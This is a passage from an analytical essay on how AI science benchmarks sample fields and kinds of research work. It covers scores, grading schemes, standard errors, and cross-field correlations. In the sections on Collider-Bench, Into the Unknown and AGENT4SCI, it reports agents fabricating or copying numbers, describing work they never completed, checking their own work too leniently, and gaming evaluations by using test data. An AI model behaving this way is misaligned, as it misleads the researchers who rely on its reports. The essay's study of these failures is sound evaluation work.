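The tasks also fall into seven domains, including genomics, medicinal chemistry and clinical science. Seven workflows and seven domains make 49 combinations, with an average of about 15 tasks each. If each task belongs to one combination, five tasks can cover at most five of the 49, and the eight biology tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science can cover at most eight.

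In one task, the model receives measurements of gene activity from many spots on a slice of a cervical tumor. It has to sort the spots into four groups, name the main cell type in each, and recommend one or two targeted drugs for the patient. Recognizing that none of the groups consists of immune cells earns 10 points on the rubric. In another task, the model has to plan how to join three pieces of DNA and insert them into a larger one. A typical rubric has 25 criteria, and a response passes if it earns 70% of the points.

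At the benchmark's release in June 2026, the best model was OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind, which passed 36.1% of the tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) breaks the result down by type of work:

| Type of task | GPT-Rosalind's pass rate |
|---|---|
| Analysis | 30.3% |
| Design and optimization | 30.7% |
| Translation | 57.7% |
| Scientific communication (nine tasks) | 71.1% |
| Text only | 45.1% |
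| With attached files or links | 28.1% |
| Numerical answer | 14.8% |

This model would have scored almost twice as high on a benchmark of only translation tasks as on one of only analysis tasks. Adding more tasks of either kind would not have closed the gap. Some of the differences may come from grading, since a numerical answer is either right or wrong, while an explanation can earn partial credit. The communication figure is also very uncertain because it is based on nine tasks.

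The choice of tasks affects conclusions about progress too. GPT-Rosalind scored 8.6 points higher than GPT-5.5 on rubric criteria about explaining mechanisms, but only 0.1 points higher on criteria that required constructing something exact, such as a DNA sequence. A test without construction tasks would not have shown that the newer model had barely improved at them.

Many of the failures were near misses. On 109 tasks, GPT-Rosalind averaged at least half of the rubric points but passed in fewer than 20% of its attempts. Liu and colleagues attribute such failures to a missed constraint, the wrong evidence, an incomplete calculation, or a failure to turn sound reasoning into a usable decision.

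In September, OpenAI reported 60.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 59.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol on a version of the benchmark called LifeSciBench Gold v1. These are probably average rubric scores, and GPT-Rosalind's average was 57.6%. If they were pass rates, they would be more than twice GPT-5.5's 25.7%. Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 have no score because they refuse most of the questions.

Liu and colleagues also had 453 other experts review the tasks, and 98.3% of the verdicts were that the tasks reflected realistic work. This is good evidence that the tasks belong in the benchmark, but little evidence about what is missing. Experts reviewing the hypothetical Benchmark C one growth-curve exercise at a time could approve all 2,000 tasks. The survey of scientists is better evidence of coverage, but it was about applied research, and the benchmark leans toward drug development. Its seven domains do not include ecology,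 for example.

LifeSciBench's tasks are much shorter, averaging four steps of reasoning or decision-making. The model gives one final response and cannot ask questions or receive feedback.

### Whole studies from raw data

The BixBench series in computational biology has moved toward longer tasks. FutureHouse presented the original BixBench as a response to tests that assessed "specific constrained tasks" and missed the open-ended nature of research. It asks agents to explore biological data sets, write code and interpret the results. Liu and colleagues now call it mostly saturated, and LLM Stats' score-tracking page, *BixBench*, lists GPT-5.5 at 80.5%.

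Several of BixBench's creators, now at the company Edison Scientific, released BixBench3 in August 2026. Each of its 20 tasks is based on a different published study. The agent receives the study's raw data, a research objective and instructions on methods, and has up to 24 hours to produce the results. The data average 67 gigabytes per task, with a maximum of 241 gigabytes. At launch, an average attempt took 6.8 hours and used 102 million tokens, the small units of text that a language model reads and writes.

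One study is about roundworms that lack a gene called *tcer-1*. The agent starts with sequencing files from normal worms and two mutant strains. It analyzes two kinds of RNA separately, then combines the results to find genes whose regulation changed. During the analysis, it must produce 14 of the benchmark's 138 output files, which Koch and colleagues call artifacts.

A program compares each artifact with the one from the original study. For a table of gene activity, it measures how well the rows match, how well the columns match and how closely the numbers agree, and multiplies the three results. An artifact passes if the product is at least 0.8. The standard is strict, since a table that scores 0.9 on all three measures gets 0.73 and fails. A task's score is the share of its artifacts that pass.

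Koch and colleagues set the cutoff at 0.80 after experts rated 25 artifacts from one agent. The artifacts that kept the main biological meaning of the original had an average score of 0.80. Unless they all scored exactly 0.80, some fell below the cutoff, so the benchmark probably fails some usable work.

When Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* (2026) launched, the best agent was GPT-5.6 Sol, with an average score of 48.0%. Gemini 4 Argon now leads the leaderboard with 52.3%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 51.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 50.2%. GPT-6 Astra has 49.2%, only 1.2 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol. On Terminal-Bench-Science, the same two models were more than 40 points apart.

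The small gain may mean that newer agents have improved less at this kind of work, or it may reflect a ceiling on the scores. An agent can do everything right and still fail to match a published study that contains an error or leaves out a detail of its method.

Koch and colleagues used a language model to label what went wrong in each run. In the lowest-scoring quarter of runs, agents stopped too early about twice as often as in all runs and were 2.2 times as likely to keep repeating a failing command. Among the 65 highest-scoring runs, one stopped too early and none got stuck this way. Choosing wrong settings for the right method was less common in the worst runs, probably because an agent has to get fairly far before it can make that mistake.

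ReplicationBench, the astrophysics benchmark by Ye and colleagues, found similar problems in 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the seven models, averaged 22%. It scored 39% when only the best of several attempts counted, so it could do many tasks it didn't do reliably.

Some agents gave up early. The limit was six hours, but the median run lasted 2 to 40 minutes, depending on the model. Others made conceptual mistakes, such as leaving out a step that requires specialist knowledge or replacing the required method with a simpler one. Agents also failed for technical reasons, including old data formats and programs that ran out of time or memory. Domain experts could spot the procedural mistakes, but Ye and colleagues warn that non-experts might not.

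An agent could in principle have memorized the answers, because the papers are public. When Ye and colleagues removed the tools for running code and made the models guess, fewer than 9% of the answers were right.

Most of ReplicationBench's tasks are much shorter than a whole study. ReplicationBench rates 72 of its 111 tasks at 4 or below on the nine-point scale, and only eight at 8 or 9. An average score over all the tasks is therefore a poor measure of how well agents do work that takes an expert weeks.

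### What an expert's plan changes

An agent can fail a long task because it cannot carry out the steps or because it does not know which steps to take. *Can AI Agents Do the Work of Drug Discovery?* (Siegel, 2026) describes an experiment that helps separate these causes. DrugDiscoveryBench, from Scale Labs and Phylo, has 82 problems in which agents look up molecular structures, calculate chemical properties, and search patents and genetic databases. In June 2026, the strongest agents solved about half of them.

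The agents did well on short problems with a few clear steps but often failed on problems with seven or eight steps, each of which depended on earlier ones. Sometimes an agent dropped a condition from the original question, took a shortcut that discarded evidence it needed, or studied the wrong subject without noticing. It then confidently submitted a wrong answer.

The testers next gave agents an expert's plan that listed the steps, their order and the tools to use, but not the answer. The agents then got perfect or near-perfect scores on tasks where they had scored zero. They still ran every query and did every calculation themselves, so they already had the skills for the individual steps of these tasks.

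Agents sometimes succeed on a second try by luck, but luck is unlikely to turn zeros into near-perfect scores. It is less clear why the plan helped. It may have supplied knowledge the agents lacked, or simply reminded them of the question as they worked. Giving agents a plan they had written themselves would help distinguish these explanations. If it worked as well as the expert's, the agents' main problem would be keeping track of the question.

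Every BixBench3 task includes a plan that names the tools, settings, comparisons and filtering rules, but the best agent still reproduces only about half of the results. The two benchmarks differ in many ways, including how strictly they grade. But BixBench3 tasks also require an agent to install software, process many gigabytes of data and recover from errors over several hours, and a plan does little to help with that.

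Tasks that give the agent a plan mainly test whether it can do the work, while tasks without one also test whether it can decide what to do. A benchmark with only one kind leaves out part of what scientists do, even if it has many tasks.

Changing the harness raised some agents' scores on DrugDiscoveryBench by as much as 17 points, and more reasoning time added almost 20 points in some cases.

### Deep or merely narrow: ten tasks in particle physics

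Collider-Bench is harder to classify. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider search for new particles by counting the collisions that meet certain conditions. Other physicists often want to use a published search to test a different theory, but they first have to show that their own simulation reproduces a prediction in the original paper.

*Collider-Bench* (Faroughy, Pang and colleagues, 2026) turns this first step into ten tasks. The agent reads the paper and simulates collisions that would produce a hypothetical particle. It then passes them through a simplified model of the detector, applies the paper's selection rules, and predicts how many collisions will fall into each bin of a histogram. It has two and a half hours to do this.

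If the published count in bin k is yₖ and the agent's prediction is ŷₖ, the error is

d = √( Σ(ŷₖ − yₖ)² / Σyₖ² ).

If the published counts are 60, 30 and 10, an agent that predicts 48, 24 and 8 is 20% too low in every bin, and d is 0.20. An agent that predicts the first two bins exactly but predicts zero for the third has a lower d, about 0.15, because large bins count for more. Faroughy and colleagues consider this weighting appropriate for checking a simulation. In one of their summaries, a prediction counts as accurate if d is below 0.33.

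The tasks are difficult because the public software only approximates what the experimental teams use, and the papers leave out details needed for an exact reproduction. A physicist working with an agent first solved each task, and no agent working alone could reliably beat those solutions on average. Agents sometimes invent numbers or copy them from public sources, so a language model checks each agent's files to see whether the numbers came from a real simulation.

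Collider-Bench is clearly deep in its tools and difficulty, but its range is narrow. Its ten tasks come from four papers, which contributed four, three, two and one. All four papers are from the same experiment, CMS, and use the same collision energy and the same amount of data. All four report searches for supersymmetry, a theory in which every known particle has an undiscovered partner.

The overlap helps diagnose failures. If an agent succeeds with one hypothetical particle and fails with another from the same paper, it probably understood the paper and made a mistake in the simulation. Faroughy and colleagues plan to add more tasks and estimate that at least ten times as many are available.

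Even within a search for new particles, the tasks cover only part of the work. The agent does not estimate the background from known physics, analyze real collisions or calculate which theories the data rule out. In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026), agents cover more of the process by carrying out a complete measurement on real data. But these demonstrations are single runs, and the paper describes Collider-Bench's controlled tests as complementary to them.

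So Collider-Bench is deep but narrow. It is valuable to physicists who reuse published searches but gives little information to those who calibrate detectors. Calling it a particle-physics benchmark makes its coverage sound much wider than it is.

### Long tasks and small samples

Benchmarks with long tasks usually have few of them, so their scores tend to be imprecise. The table gives the largest possible standard error of each benchmark's score, in points out of 100, given its number of tasks. Partial credit usually makes the error smaller. Tasks from the same paper tend to have related results, so the last column counts each paper as a single result.

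| Benchmark | Length of one attempt | Tasks | Largest standard error, by task | Largest standard error, by paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LifeSciBench | One response, four steps on average | 750 | 1.8 | – |
| DrugDiscoveryBench | Seven or eight steps in the long tasks | 82 | 5.5 | – |
| ReplicationBench | Up to 6 hours | 111 in 20 papers | 4.7 | 11.2 |
| Collider-Bench | Up to 2.5 hours | 10 in 4 papers | 15.8 | 25.0 |
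| BixBench3 | Up to 24 hours | 20 in 20 papers | 11.2 | 11.2 |

BixBench3 has 138 artifacts, but those from one study share the same raw data and the same agent run, and later ones are built from earlier ones. If the agent misreads the sample labels, it can get many artifacts wrong at once. The score is therefore closer to an average of 20 results than of 138.

The artifacts are also unevenly spread across studies. The task index of Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* dataset lists between 4 and 14 artifacts per study, and nine of the 20 studies have only four. Every study counts equally, so those nine account for 45% of the score, although their 36 artifacts are about a quarter of the total.

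The top ten agents on the leaderboard are within 6.3 points of each other, from 52.3% to 46.0%. If an agent's scores on individual studies have a standard deviation of 35 points, which is a reasonable guess, the standard error of its average over 20 studies is about 8 points. The order of those ten agents could easily change with a different set of studies.

Claude Opus 5, for example, came seventh at launch, with 40.6%, largely because it broke the formatting rules in three studies. In one of them, it replaced the required column names with its own, and the grading program treated the columns as missing. Following a format is part of the job, but without those three studies Opus 5 would have come second with 45.5%, just behind GPT-5.6 Sol with 45.8%.

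### Whether one long workflow can stand for a field

One objection to the second premise is that a few tasks may cover most of a field if each is long enough, because a complete study uses many of the field's skills. An agent that analyzes a sequencing experiment has to install software, check the data, match the sequences to a genome, count them, run statistical tests and interpret the results. Five studies of this kind may reveal more about an agent's abilities than fifty short questions would.

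BixBench3's 20 studies involve 17 types of laboratory measurement and nine scientific domains, but 16 of them use transcriptomics, which measures gene activity through RNA. Only two use proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins, and only one uses data on microbial communities. Three studies picked at random would have about a 28% chance of including any proteomics, and making the RNA studies longer would not raise that chance.

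If every study drew on the same skills, any two models should tend to do badly on the same studies. Koch and colleagues correlated the scores of each pair of models across the studies and found values from −0.27 to 0.99, where 1 means that two models ranked the studies in the same order and 0 means no relationship. Some models therefore seem to have quite different strengths.

Each model attempted each study only once, though, and with only 20 studies, chance could easily produce a correlation anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4 for two models with unrelated strengths. Koch and colleagues' example is also weaker than it looks. GLM 5.2 scored 50% and GPT-5.5 scored 25% on a study of gene regulation in fruit flies, but that study has only four artifacts, so the scores differ by one artifact.

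The differences between domains are also hard to interpret. Agents did best in microbiology, evolution and ecology, and immunology, and worst in neuroscience and cell biology. They averaged 10% on studies with more than 100 gigabytes of data, compared with 37% on those with less than 50. About two studies per domain are too few to tell whether neuroscience itself is difficult for agents or its data sets happen to be large.

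Another weakness of a long workflow as a test of many skills is that an early mistake can spoil the later steps. Koch's (2026) summary on Edison Scientific's website, *BixBench3*, describes a general decline along the chain, from 30% for artifacts made directly from raw data to 24% for those three or more steps away. The full paper also reports 44% for artifacts two steps away, the highest of the three figures. An imperfect first result evidently doesn't always ruin the next one. For example, a list of the most affected genes may be correct even if the underlying counts are slightly off.

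When an agent fails at the third step or later, testers cannot tell from the score alone whether it lacked the skill or started from bad input. They could find out by giving it the published result of the previous step. That would split one long task into several shorter ones, which would test the separate skills better but would no longer test whether the agent can complete a whole study.

The strongest evidence against the objection is that every BixBench3 task specifies which analyses to run and which methods to use. Koch and colleagues explain that automatic grading requires this, because an agent that chose a different but valid method could produce results that don't match the published ones. As a result, the agent never chooses a question, designs an experiment or decides what to do after an unclear result, and nearly all of its work is analysis in LifeSciBench's terms.

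A few long studies can therefore cover much of one kind of work, and may do so better than many short questions. But their length doesn't compensate for work that none of them includes. BixBench3 would need more proteomics studies to measure performance in proteomics reliably, however long its existing ones are.

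## Why covering many fields is not covering many kinds of work

A benchmark's coverage depends on both the fields its tasks come from and the kinds of scientific work they require. Nearly all the work in BixBench3 is analysis, and adding studies from chemistry or astronomy would not change that.

### A grid of fields and kinds of work

An ecologist who studies a disease of frogs could give an agent five quite different jobs:

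- Reading literature: find earlier studies of the disease and summarize what they agree on.
- Analyzing data: estimate from field counts how fast the disease is spreading.
- Reproducing a result: repeat a published analysis and check whether the numbers hold up.
- Improving a method: make a model that predicts outbreaks more accurate.
- Choosing and pursuing a question: decide what to study next, such as why one population survives, and carry out the study.

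A chemist or a geologist could list jobs of the same five kinds, so fields and kinds of work form a grid. For the hypothetical university with twenty science departments, the grid has 100 cells. A benchmark of 100 tasks could include five data-analysis tasks from each department, which would cover every field but fill only 20 cells. If it instead included one task of each kind from each department, it would fill all 100 cells, although a single task per cell gives a very imprecise result.

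### Eleven fields and one kind of work

AGENT4SCI covers many fields but only one kind of work. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark's 25 tasks from 20 published machine-learning benchmarks in 11 fields, including astronomy, ecology, genomics and geology. Some tasks involve models that find dead trees in images, design RNA molecules, forecast carbon or remove noise from dark-matter data.

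The agent's job is the same in all 25 tasks. It receives the best published model, along with the paper, code and training data, and has 12 hours and eight powerful graphics processors to raise the model's score. A separate agent then runs the improved model on test data that the first agent has never seen. If the published score is b and the new score is s, the improvement is

Δ = (s − b)/|b| × 100%,

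with the sign reversed when a lower score is better.

Claude Opus 4.6 achieved an average improvement of 10.4%, and Codex with GPT-5.4 achieved 4.4%. At least one of the four agents beat the published result on each of the 20 benchmarks. Opus improved a model of electricity grids by 64.4% and a pair of Mars image models by 46.4%, and these two benchmarks account for 5.5 of its 10.4 points. Its average on the other 18 was about 5%.

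These gains required little knowledge of the sciences involved. For the electricity grids, Opus changed what the model minimizes during training, raised one weight and adjusted the learning rate. For one of the Mars tasks, it replaced the object detector with a better one. Zhong and colleagues found that agents in every field mostly used standard engineering techniques like these and rarely made changes specific to the scientific problem.

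The benchmark deliberately covers many sciences to test whether the same engineering routines work across them, and the results are good evidence that they do. But an ecologist can learn from the results only that agents can improve a forecasting model, not whether agents can plan a survey or interpret a surprising count.

The selection criteria partly explain why the tasks involve such similar work. Zhong and colleagues kept only benchmarks with a clear metric, usable code and a baseline they could reproduce. At one conference, 10 of 497 candidates qualified. Such rules make grading reliable but exclude most work that has no single number to improve.

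An agent's instructions also affect the kind of work it does on a task. When Zhong and colleagues added guidance on generating research ideas and managing experiments, Opus's average improvement rose from 10.4% to 20.1%, and its changes became more varied and more specific to the field, though the task was still to raise a score.

### Two benchmarks with opposite results

*REE* (Research Entrance Exam; Xuan, November 2026) is a larger test of the same kind of work, with 100 problems from 23 fields. Each problem begins with a working program, which the agent has up to 12 hours to improve. The agent wins if its program scores higher than an established expert solution.

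Claude Opus 5.5 won on 86% of the problems and GPT-6.1 Sol on 81%. On average, both passed the expert solution within two hours. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026), GLM-5.3 won on 67 problems and Grok 4.7 on 61. Opus 5.5 won by more than five points on 72 problems, which means few of its wins were narrow. As in AGENT4SCI, the best programs mostly adapted or combined methods established in the field.

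*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), published a month earlier, introduced a benchmark of 15 follow-ups to existing papers. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed the follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions that a good one would have to meet. Nine agents attempted each follow-up, and none of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions.

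Some of the follow-ups resemble REE problems, such as finding a faster way to reconstruct a function from measurements. About half are more exploratory. In one, the agent must find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output becomes wrong. The agent has to decide which experiments would answer the question, and it has no single score to improve.

Each submission consists of a paper, its code and the experiment logs. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, checks the submission against three sets of conditions. The integrity conditions cover honesty, such as whether the paper's numbers match the logs. The completeness conditions cover the required files and records, and the sufficiency conditions cover whether the work achieves what the scientist asked for. The agents see all the conditions before they start.

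| | REE | Into the Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 in 23 fields | 15 in 7 fields |
| Starting point | A working program | A paper with its code and data, and a new direction |
| Time | Up to 12 hours | No limit; about 14 hours on average |
| Result | A better program | A paper, code and logs |
| Grading | Automatic, on hidden test cases | A language model with a list of conditions |
| Success | A higher score than the expert's | Every condition met |
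| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86 of 100 | 0 of 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 67 of 100 | 0 of 15 |

### What could explain the gap

Weaker models do not explain the gap between the two results, since Opus 5.5 and GLM-5.3 took both tests. The small number of follow-ups does not explain it either, because the 95% Wilson intervals for Opus 5.5 are far apart, at 78% to 91% in REE and 0% to 20% in Into the Unknown. Lack of time is also an unlikely explanation, because the agents writing papers had no time limit, and the benchmark's software restarted them up to five times if they stopped early.

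Strict grading explains part of the gap. Opus 5.5 met 90% of the integrity conditions and 80% of the others, but a submission failed if it missed even one condition. An agent with an 80% chance of meeting each of 20 independent conditions would meet all of them only about 1% of the time.

Lee and colleagues also report a more lenient grading, in which a submission needs to meet only 90% of each set of conditions. Under this grading, 60% of Opus 5.5's submissions passed on integrity, 27% on completeness and 20% on sufficiency. At most 20% could therefore have passed all three, which is still far below 86%.

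Much of the remaining gap may come from requirements that have no counterpart in REE. Required files or records, such as training logs and a timestamped plan written before the experiments, were inadequate in 128 of the 135 submissions, while 83 submissions missed the scientific targets. The other 52 (39%) had no recorded failure on those targets, and this percentage is closer to what REE measures than the overall score of zero.

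The integrity failures are less likely to be mere paperwork errors. Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed at least one integrity condition. In 90, the paper did not match the code; in 85, the numbers contradicted the evidence; and in 68, the paper reported work the agent had not completed. Only GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.5 had any submissions that met all the integrity conditions.

In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four mathematical functions at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then based its checking program on the faulty schedule, so the program reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, and the agent never noticed that four were missing. Lee and colleagues examined the records of 64 submissions and found overly lenient checking in 58.

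A mistake of this kind does much less damage in REE, because hidden test cases determine the score even if the agent is wrong about its own progress. In Into the Unknown, the agent's report is the product, so checking its own work is part of the task. AGENT4SCI's pilot study illustrates the difference. When agents worked directly with the original code and data, they gamed the evaluation in 5 of 12 tasks, for example by using the test data to choose a model. After Zhong and colleagues moved the final scoring out of the agents' reach, auditors found no misconduct.

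The grader may have made mistakes too. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a separate study of the same submissions, GPT-6 Astra judged each one four times and had to justify every verdict in writing. GPT-6 Astra was also one of the nine competitors and received the highest marks. Bias toward its own work could have affected the ranking, but it would not explain why all nine agents failed.

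The two results therefore don't prove that agents are good at improving methods and bad at pursuing questions. Agents also failed every follow-up that had a clear target to beat, so the open-endedness of the other follow-ups cannot be the whole explanation. The fields also differ, since Into the Unknown is mostly physics, chemistry, materials science and computing, and has no biology.

There is also no comparison with people. An expert has already solved every REE problem, but nobody has carried out the 15 follow-ups, and some of them may not work. A zero shows that the agents did not meet the scientists' standard, but not how often another scientist would meet it with the same resources.

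EconoTimes notes that each agent attempted each REE problem only once, and that the test leaves out physical experiments, new data collection and any work that a person would have to judge. Beating an expert's program is impressive, but the expert had to do much more than write the program. Someone first had to decide that the problem was worth solving and how to measure success.

A better experiment would change one thing at a time. Testers could require agents to write a paper about their improved REE program, and then grade the paper for integrity and completeness. If most of the 86% failed, the cause would be reporting and record-keeping, not the difficulty of open questions.

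### AstaBench: four kinds of work, mostly in one field

AstaBench is nearly the reverse of AGENT4SCI. Bragg and colleagues grouped its eleven component benchmarks by kind of work, and most of the problems come from computer science. It has 1,918 test problems and another 486 for developers to use while building an agent.

| Category | Component benchmarks | Test problems | Share | Main fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
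| Literature understanding | 5 | 617 | 32% | Computer science, biology |
| Code and execution | 3 | 982 | 51% | Computer science |
| Data analysis | 1 | 239 | 12% | Mixed |
| End-to-end discovery | 2 | 80 | 4% | Computer science |

AstaBench's literature problems include finding papers, answering questions about them and writing long reports. In one set, according to Ai2, the institute behind the benchmark, the agent builds a table comparing several papers, and the score depends on how well the table matches a published one. The coding problems range from short data-science exercises to repeating the experiments in a paper. In data analysis, the agent looks for a hypothesis that a data set supports. The end-to-end problems start with an idea and finish with code and a written report.

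In AstaBench, 73% of the test problems come from computer science, 8% come from biology, and the rest come from sets that mix fields. An astronomer could use it to learn that an agent is better at searching papers than at analyzing data, but would have to assume that the same is true in astronomy.

The components differ so much in size that the overall score depends on how one combines them. Suppose an agent scores 80% on code, 50% on literature, 30% on data analysis and 20% on end-to-end discovery. Its overall score is 62% if every problem counts equally and 45% if every category does. Weighting categories equally gives one end-to-end problem about 12 times the weight of a coding problem. If problems are weighted equally instead, nearly half of the score would come from a single set of 900 data-science exercises.

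Neither choice is right for everyone. A laboratory that mainly wants help with reading should look at the literature score and ignore the overall one.

The first results, from August 2025, are now out of date, but they show how unevenly agents performed at the time. Bragg and colleagues tested 57 agents, only 18 of which could attempt all four categories. The best, Ai2's own Asta v0, scored 53.0% overall, and a general agent running GPT-5 came second with 43.3%. No agent scored above 34% in data analysis, while the best three tools for answering questions from the literature scored about 85% or more on one component.

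Those percentages come from different grading methods, so the gap between 34% and 85% does not directly measure ability. Comparing agents on the same component is safer. Asta Paper Finder, a specialized search agent, scored more than twice as high as its closest rival at finding papers. Asta v0 sent each problem to one of five specialized helper agents. GPT-5 improved the general agent but made three of Ai2's specialized agents worse than they had been with earlier models. An agent's overall score would therefore have been a poor basis for choosing one for a particular job.

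### Where the benchmarks fall in the grid

Several other recent benchmarks cover other combinations of field and kind of work. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) covers 13 areas of computer science, and its tasks mostly require agents to beat code that a paper's authors released. In *ResearchClawBench* (2026), agents receive raw data and related literature from one of ten fields and try to match a published study they cannot see. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) has 82 unsolved problems in mathematics and theoretical physics.

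The table groups benchmarks by the number of fields they cover. AstaBench has one entry for each kind of work, and each entry is placed according to the fields that supply most of its problems.

| Fields | Reading literature | Analyzing data | Reproducing a result | Improving a method | Pursuing a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or two | AstaBench | – | BixBench3, AstaBench | *FrontierCS 2* | *OpenProblemBench*, AstaBench |
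| Three to ten | – | SciWorkBench, AstaBench | – | – | Into the Unknown, *ResearchClawBench* |
| More than ten | – | – | PaperBenchX | AGENT4SCI, REE | – |

The benchmarks that cover the most fields test the kinds of work that are easiest to grade. A builder can add a field to REE by finding another program, an expert solution and a set of test cases. Adding a field to Into the Unknown requires a scientist in that field to give away an unpublished idea and specify what would count as success. Terminal-Bench-Science covers 20 fields and includes several kinds of task, but Lee and colleagues point out that each task is a workflow its contributor has already run.

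Scores in the last column tend to be low. GPT-6 Astra, the best of seven systems on *OpenProblemBench*, solved 14.0% of the problems, as judged by language models. The best agent on *ResearchClawBench* averaged 21.5 points, where 50 means the work is as good as the published study. Newer models would probably do better. In *EurekaBench* (2026), which also belongs in this column, agents run repeated experiments to find the mechanism behind observations that scientists have only partly explained.

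These benchmarks mostly test how well agents pursue a question, because the builders have already chosen it. An older benchmark, MLR-Bench, lets agents propose their own ideas and uses language models to review the finished papers. Lee and colleagues cite its finding that about 80% of the coding-agent tasks contained fabricated or invalid results. They prefer to set the research direction in advance, partly because a weak paper on a question the agent chose could result from a bad idea, bad execution or both.

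One column can also contain tasks of very different difficulty. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 passed 58% of the tasks in FrontierCS 2 and 86% of those in REE. Both benchmarks involve beating an expert's program. But in FrontierCS 2, the builders delete the paper's main contribution from the code, and the agent has five hours to write something better. In REE, the agent starts with a working program and has more than ten hours.

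### Whether the grid is arbitrary

Real research mixes the five kinds of work. In AGENT4SCI, an agent that improves a model also reads a paper and analyzes errors. A follow-up in Into the Unknown can involve every kind except choosing the question. Zhang and colleagues explicitly allow a SciWorkBench task to cover several stages of research.

Benchmark builders do not agree on the divisions either. AstaBench has four categories, LifeSciBench has seven workflows, and SciWorkBench's framework has eight stages, from forming a hypothesis to revising the conclusion. If the grid had different columns, some of its empty cells would be filled or disappear.

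Fields have blurry boundaries too. Biophysics, for example, could count as biology or physics, but people still find it useful to ask whether a benchmark includes any chemistry. A rough division is worth keeping if agents perform differently on the two sides, and the 2025 AstaBench results suggest they did.

Kinds of work are easier to tell apart when we ask what the score depends on. In AGENT4SCI, an agent that ignores the paper scores the same as one that reads it carefully, provided their final models are equally good. The benchmark therefore tests how well agents improve a method, not how well they read literature, even though the task involves both.

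Into the Unknown, by contrast, has separate conditions for several kinds of work. Of the 135 submissions, 63 failed requirements on literature or originality, 104 had inadequate analysis or explanation, and 120 failed requirements on methods. These counts aren't directly comparable, since some categories may have more conditions than others. But they show that a long task can measure several kinds of work if the graders report the parts separately.

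The objection applies most strongly to using the number of filled cells as a measure of quality. Splitting "analyzing data" into cleaning, plotting and testing would triple the number of cells in that column without adding any tasks. The grid helps find work that a benchmark leaves out, but it cannot show how many columns are necessary.

An experiment could help show whether results on one kind of work are enough to choose an agent for the others. Testers could take the 15 papers behind Into the Unknown and give agents several jobs based on each one: review the earlier literature, reproduce the main result, improve the method and pursue the new direction. For each paper, the field, data and software would stay the same while the kind of work changed. If the same agents did best on every job, benchmark builders could test one kind of work and use the remaining tasks to cover more fields.

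## How far ability in one field predicts ability in another

The third premise is that results in other fields cannot make up for having only a few tasks in one field. Whether this is true depends on how strongly agents' abilities in different scientific fields are correlated.

### What a correlation between fields is worth

Most of the correlations below are Spearman correlations, which compare rankings. They range from 1, when agents rank in the same order in both fields, to −1, when the order is reversed.

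For two fields in which abilities follow bell curves with an ordinary correlation of r, a little mathematics turns r into something more useful. Take two agents at random and see which is better at chemistry. The chance that the same agent is also better at ecology is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

Knowing an agent's ability in chemistry also shrinks the uncertainty about its ability in ecology to √(1 − r²) of what it was.

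| Correlation (r) | Chance that the better chemist is also the better ecologist | Uncertainty about ecology that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.45 | 65% | 89% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 66% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 31% |

A correlation of 0.45 between scores in two fields removes only about a tenth of the uncertainty in predicting one from the other, though it would count as substantial in much of social science. A few chemistry tasks can replace ecology tasks only if the correlation between the two fields is very high.

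### The case for one general ability

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists describe this pattern with a single general factor. Language models show a similar and often stronger pattern. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) analyzed results from 22 benchmarks and found much less variety than the benchmarks' categories suggest.

The Open LLM Leaderboard ranks 4,576 models on six tests, and every pair of tests correlates positively. The rankings on BBH, a reasoning test, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, have a correlation of 0.96, so running both adds almost no information over running one.

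Models' scores are just as closely correlated across the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, which include biology, chemistry and economics. The average correlation between two subjects is 0.95, and the correlation between mathematics and physics is 0.99. A model that beats another in biology will therefore usually beat it in economics too, although the two subjects have little in common.

Model size accounts for part of the correlation between tests. Larger models tend to be better at most things, so comparing large and small models produces positive correlations. But when Sha and Zhao adjusted for size, all the pairs of tests on the leaderboard still correlated positively.

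If agents in science behaved like this, the third premise would be false. An agent's results on 70 tasks across 20 fields would be nearly as informative about its ability in ecology as its results on 70 ecology tasks, at least for ranking agents.

### Effective dimensionality

Sha and Zhao measure variety with effective dimensionality (ED), an estimate of how many independent rankings of the models a benchmark contains. An ED of 1 means that the models rank in the same order on every task, and higher values mean that different models do better on different tasks.

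A small example shows the calculation. Four agents attempt two ecology tasks and two chemistry tasks, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure:

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecology 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ecology 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chemistry 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Chemistry 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first step is to subtract each row's average, ½ here, which leaves only the differences between agents. The ecology rows become (½, ½, −½, −½) and the chemistry rows become (½, −½, ½, −½).

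The next step, singular value decomposition, splits the table into independent patterns. Each pattern has a singular value, σ, and σ² is the amount of variation that follows the pattern. In this example the ecology and chemistry patterns are already independent, because multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results gives zero. Each task contributes 4 × ¼ = 1 to its own pattern, so σ² is 2 for ecology and 2 for chemistry. The effective dimensionality is

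ED = (Σσ²)²/Σσ⁴ = (2 + 2)²/(2² + 2²) = 16/8 = 2.

If the agents' chemistry results had been identical to their ecology results, all the variation would follow one pattern, so σ² would be 4 and ED would be 16/16 = 1. If three tasks followed the ecology pattern and one followed the chemistry pattern, ED would be 16/(9 + 1) = 1.6.

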